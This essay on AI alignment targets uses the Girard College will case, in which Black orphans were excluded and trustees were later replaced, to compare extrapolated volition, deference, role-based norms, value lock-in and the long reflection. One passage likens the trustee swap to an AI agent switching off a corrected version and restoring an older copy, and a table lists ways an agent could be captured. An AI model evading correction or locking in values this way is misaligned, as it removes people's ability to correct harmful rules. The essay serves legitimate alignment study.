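Under coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, an AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. It would then act where these wishes largely agreed. Such a system could reject a norm that nearly everyone accepts. In 1848, it might have concluded that informed Philadelphians would not want to exclude Black orphans, 120 years before the trustees were forced to admit them.

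Judges have tried a small version of this exercise on Girard and reached opposite conclusions. McLaughlin found it "inconceivable" that Girard would not be "quietly happy" with an integrated school in the changed world of 1968. Stern thought Girard knew his own wishes best and had stated them. The applicants had suggested that, because Black children were slaves, it never occurred to Girard to admit them. But Pennsylvania had begun abolishing slavery in 1780, and Philadelphia reportedly had 15,000 free Black people when he wrote his will.

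The rest of the will doesn't settle the question. Justice Bell, who agreed with Stern, noted that Girard left money to a hospital and a school for deaf people without mentioning race, but restricted another gift to poor white housekeepers. Girard also freed a Black woman, Hannah, and left her $200 a year. These provisions could suggest that he was generous and would have changed his mind, or that he chose his words carefully and wrote "white" only when he meant it.

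More evidence about Girard might not settle what he would have wanted on reflection. In *On the Limits of Idealized Values*, Joe Carlsmith doubts that there is always a single fact about what an idealised version of someone would want. With better information in 1830, Girard might still have excluded Black boys, but he might not have if he had grown up alongside them. Somebody has to decide which change counts as the real improvement. Carroll and colleagues raise a similar objection when they classify extrapolated volition as a privileged reward, because picking the correct view is already a moral decision.

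Yudkowsky's proposal concerns everybody's wishes, so it would at least have taken the excluded families into account, unlike the judges' guesses about one man. Its worst failure would be hard to spot, because an agent could announce that our wiser selves want something we find horrifying, and we would have no independent way to check.

### Who may correct the agent

Another approach is to give the agent no final moral view and have it defer to whoever may legitimately correct it. Others can then correct the founders' mistakes, even ones the founders didn't foresee. This would have been difficult in Philadelphia because several authorities disagreed. An agent that obeyed the city and state governments would have supported the boys' admission in the 1950s, while one that obeyed Pennsylvania's courts would have excluded Black boys until 1968. An agent that obeyed the U.S. Supreme Court would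 probably have changed its conduct in 1957, but that court sent the case back without ordering anyone to admit the boys, and in 1958 it declined to review the change of trustees.

The change of trustees was a way of avoiding correction. Once the city board could no longer lawfully exclude Black boys, the Orphans' Court replaced it with trustees who it believed still could. They swore to manage the will as Girard had written it, and one later testified, "That is what we all assumed anyhow." The equivalent for an AI agent would be switching off the version that had accepted a correction and restoring an older copy. Judge Van Dusen, who agreed with the 1968 result, defended the state judges as conscientious and pointed out that the law had developed since 1957. If he was right about the judges, people acting in good faith can also defeat a correction.

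The correction worked partly by luck. Girard wanted a trustee that would never die, and Stern suggests that he chose the city of Philadelphia because it had no trust companies yet. Stern also held that the Fourteenth Amendment did not apply to purely private trusts. If Girard could have appointed an immortal private trustee, such as an AI agent, the lawyers of the 1960s might have had no case. Even so, the correction took fourteen years, and by then the two boys refused in 1954 were adults.

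In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow norms that suit their social roles and that the affected people agree on, instead of trying to satisfy preferences. A trustee's role includes keeping honest accounts, not favouring friends, and asking a court before departing from the trust's terms. A head teacher's role includes looking after every child in the school. Such duties can guide much of an agent's daily work, and it can follow them without knowing what Girard would have wanted or what humanity will want in 2100.

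But the norms of a role also reflect their period. In 1956 Pennsylvania's highest court said that a good trustee of this school would turn Black boys away. The most important part of the proposal is therefore its requirement that affected people agree on the norms, though designers still have to decide who counts as affected. Families outside the wall were plainly affected, yet nobody had asked for their agreement.

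### How long could an agent keep its founder's values?

Human trustees did not follow Girard's will perfectly. They got permission to sell land and grant longer leases, and in 2009 they suspended weekend boarding without asking a court. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that institutions run by advanced AI could follow a set of values far more faithfully, for millions and perhaps trillions of years.

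Part of their argument rests on digital error correction. Suppose a computer stores three copies of an instruction, and each has an independent 1% chance of being corrupted in any year. If the computer compares the copies every year and restores the majority version, it loses the instruction only when at least two copies fail in the same year, which has about a 0.03% chance of happening. With five copies, the chance falls to about 0.001%, and storing them in different places protects them against local disasters.

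Preserving the words doesn't settle how they apply to new cases. Girard's trustees had to decide whether "orphan" meant a child who had lost a father or one who had lost both parents. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could keep a detailed simulation of a person's mind and consult it about such questions. Stern wrote that Girard's voice "speaks from the grave", and a simulation of him could also answer new questions. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* adds that AI systems could enforce a constitution or treaty as its drafters wrote it, long after they had died.

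Hanson's objection that long-lived organisations change their values fits what happened to the leases and apprenticeships. It fits the racial rule less well, since the trustees kept that rule until a court stopped them. The trustees changed terms that inconvenienced them much more readily than one that was unjust to others. If Forethought's essay on stickiness is right, developers could remove a specific rule like "admit only white boys" from a future model more easily than they could remove a general sense of which children belong in the school.

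These arguments show that such preservation may become possible, not that anyone will attempt it. An agent also needs money, legal standing and protection from rivals for as long as it runs. Girard's will had all of these, and it still lost to a constitutional amendment adopted 37 years after his death.

### The long reflection

If nobody knows which values deserve to last, it may be best to postpone the choice. MacAskill calls the ideal version of this the long reflection, a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and can debate what a good life and a good society would be. Overcoming Bias quotes passages that recommend many centuries of this before people do anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. MacAskill admits that, paradoxically, people would have to lock in some institutions, such as protections for free speech, to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

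Hanson objects that expert deliberation hasn't done much to change values so far. He also argues that any central power strong enough to organise a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations during it, could itself fix values permanently. He thinks values would converge much faster under such a power than under competition, and complains that MacAskill doesn't consider this risk.

The Girard case gives Hanson some support. Lawyers had made most of the arguments against excluding Black boys by 1957, but the school kept them out until after months of protest and a second lawsuit. Competition for pupils later helped open it to other children. Enrolment fell into the 200s in the late 1970s, and ExplorePAHistory reports that the trustees then raised the age limit, accepted boys who had lost their mothers, and removed the restriction on girls to attract more children. The trustees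 were also under pressure from a lawsuit over the exclusion of girls.

Competition had not helped Black boys, because the school had a large endowment and plenty of white applicants. Deliberation mattered too, because protesters alone could not have ordered the trustees to admit anyone. But the Amendment that the judges relied on came out of a civil war as well as a debate. In a long reflection that gave excluded people no way to force a decision, people might have discussed Girard's will for another century.

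### Stable enough to last, open enough to correct

A target is easy to capture if anyone can change it, but its mistakes can't be corrected if nobody can. The table shows whether the Girard agent's target has either problem.

| Target | What would have let a Black boy in | How someone could capture the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Founder's decisions | A law that overrides the will | Control who interprets the founder's words |
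| Present preferences | Support from most of the people it counts | Decide whom it counts |
| Changing preferences | A lasting change in their views | Persuade them, perhaps through the agent |
| Weighted selves | Enough weight on later selves | Set the weights or the forecast |
| Idealised wishes | A finding that informed people would want it | Choose the method of idealisation |
| Deference | An order from a recognised authority | Replace the authority or the agent |
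| Role-based norms | A revised standard for trustees | Control who writes the standard |

A system aligned to its founders' decisions is the hardest for anyone to take over, but also the hardest to correct. One aligned to people's present preferences is among the easiest to correct, but also among the easiest to take over. More sophisticated targets have the same trade-off, because each moves control of the system somewhere less visible, such as a set of weights.

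Combining these approaches seems better than relying on any one of them. An agent could follow role-based norms in its daily work and defer to an outside authority on changes to its purpose. Terms that protect the people it serves, like Girard's promise of a home and his ban on spending capital, should be hard to change, but terms that shut people out should be easier to challenge. The people shut out have no influence over the agent's daily work, and the agent's records contain little about them.

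Trust law largely treats these two kinds of term alike. Simpson explains that a clause naming the beneficiaries or defining what they receive belongs to the substance of the gift, so courts can't alter it as a detail of management. The word "white" therefore had the same protection as the promise of a bed. Designers of a long-lived agent don't have to copy this rule. They could require the agent to report whom it turns away and why, and let those people appeal to a body that neither the agent nor its operator appoints. The federal courts served as such a body in Philadelphia, after the state's courts had chosen the trustees.

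If excluded children can appeal, so can people who want the money. Girard's relatives also went to court, and the judges rejected their case in 1844. Protecting the endowment depended on judges who could tell a claim to share in the school from an attempt to take its money. An agent's designers would need reviewers who can make the same distinction.
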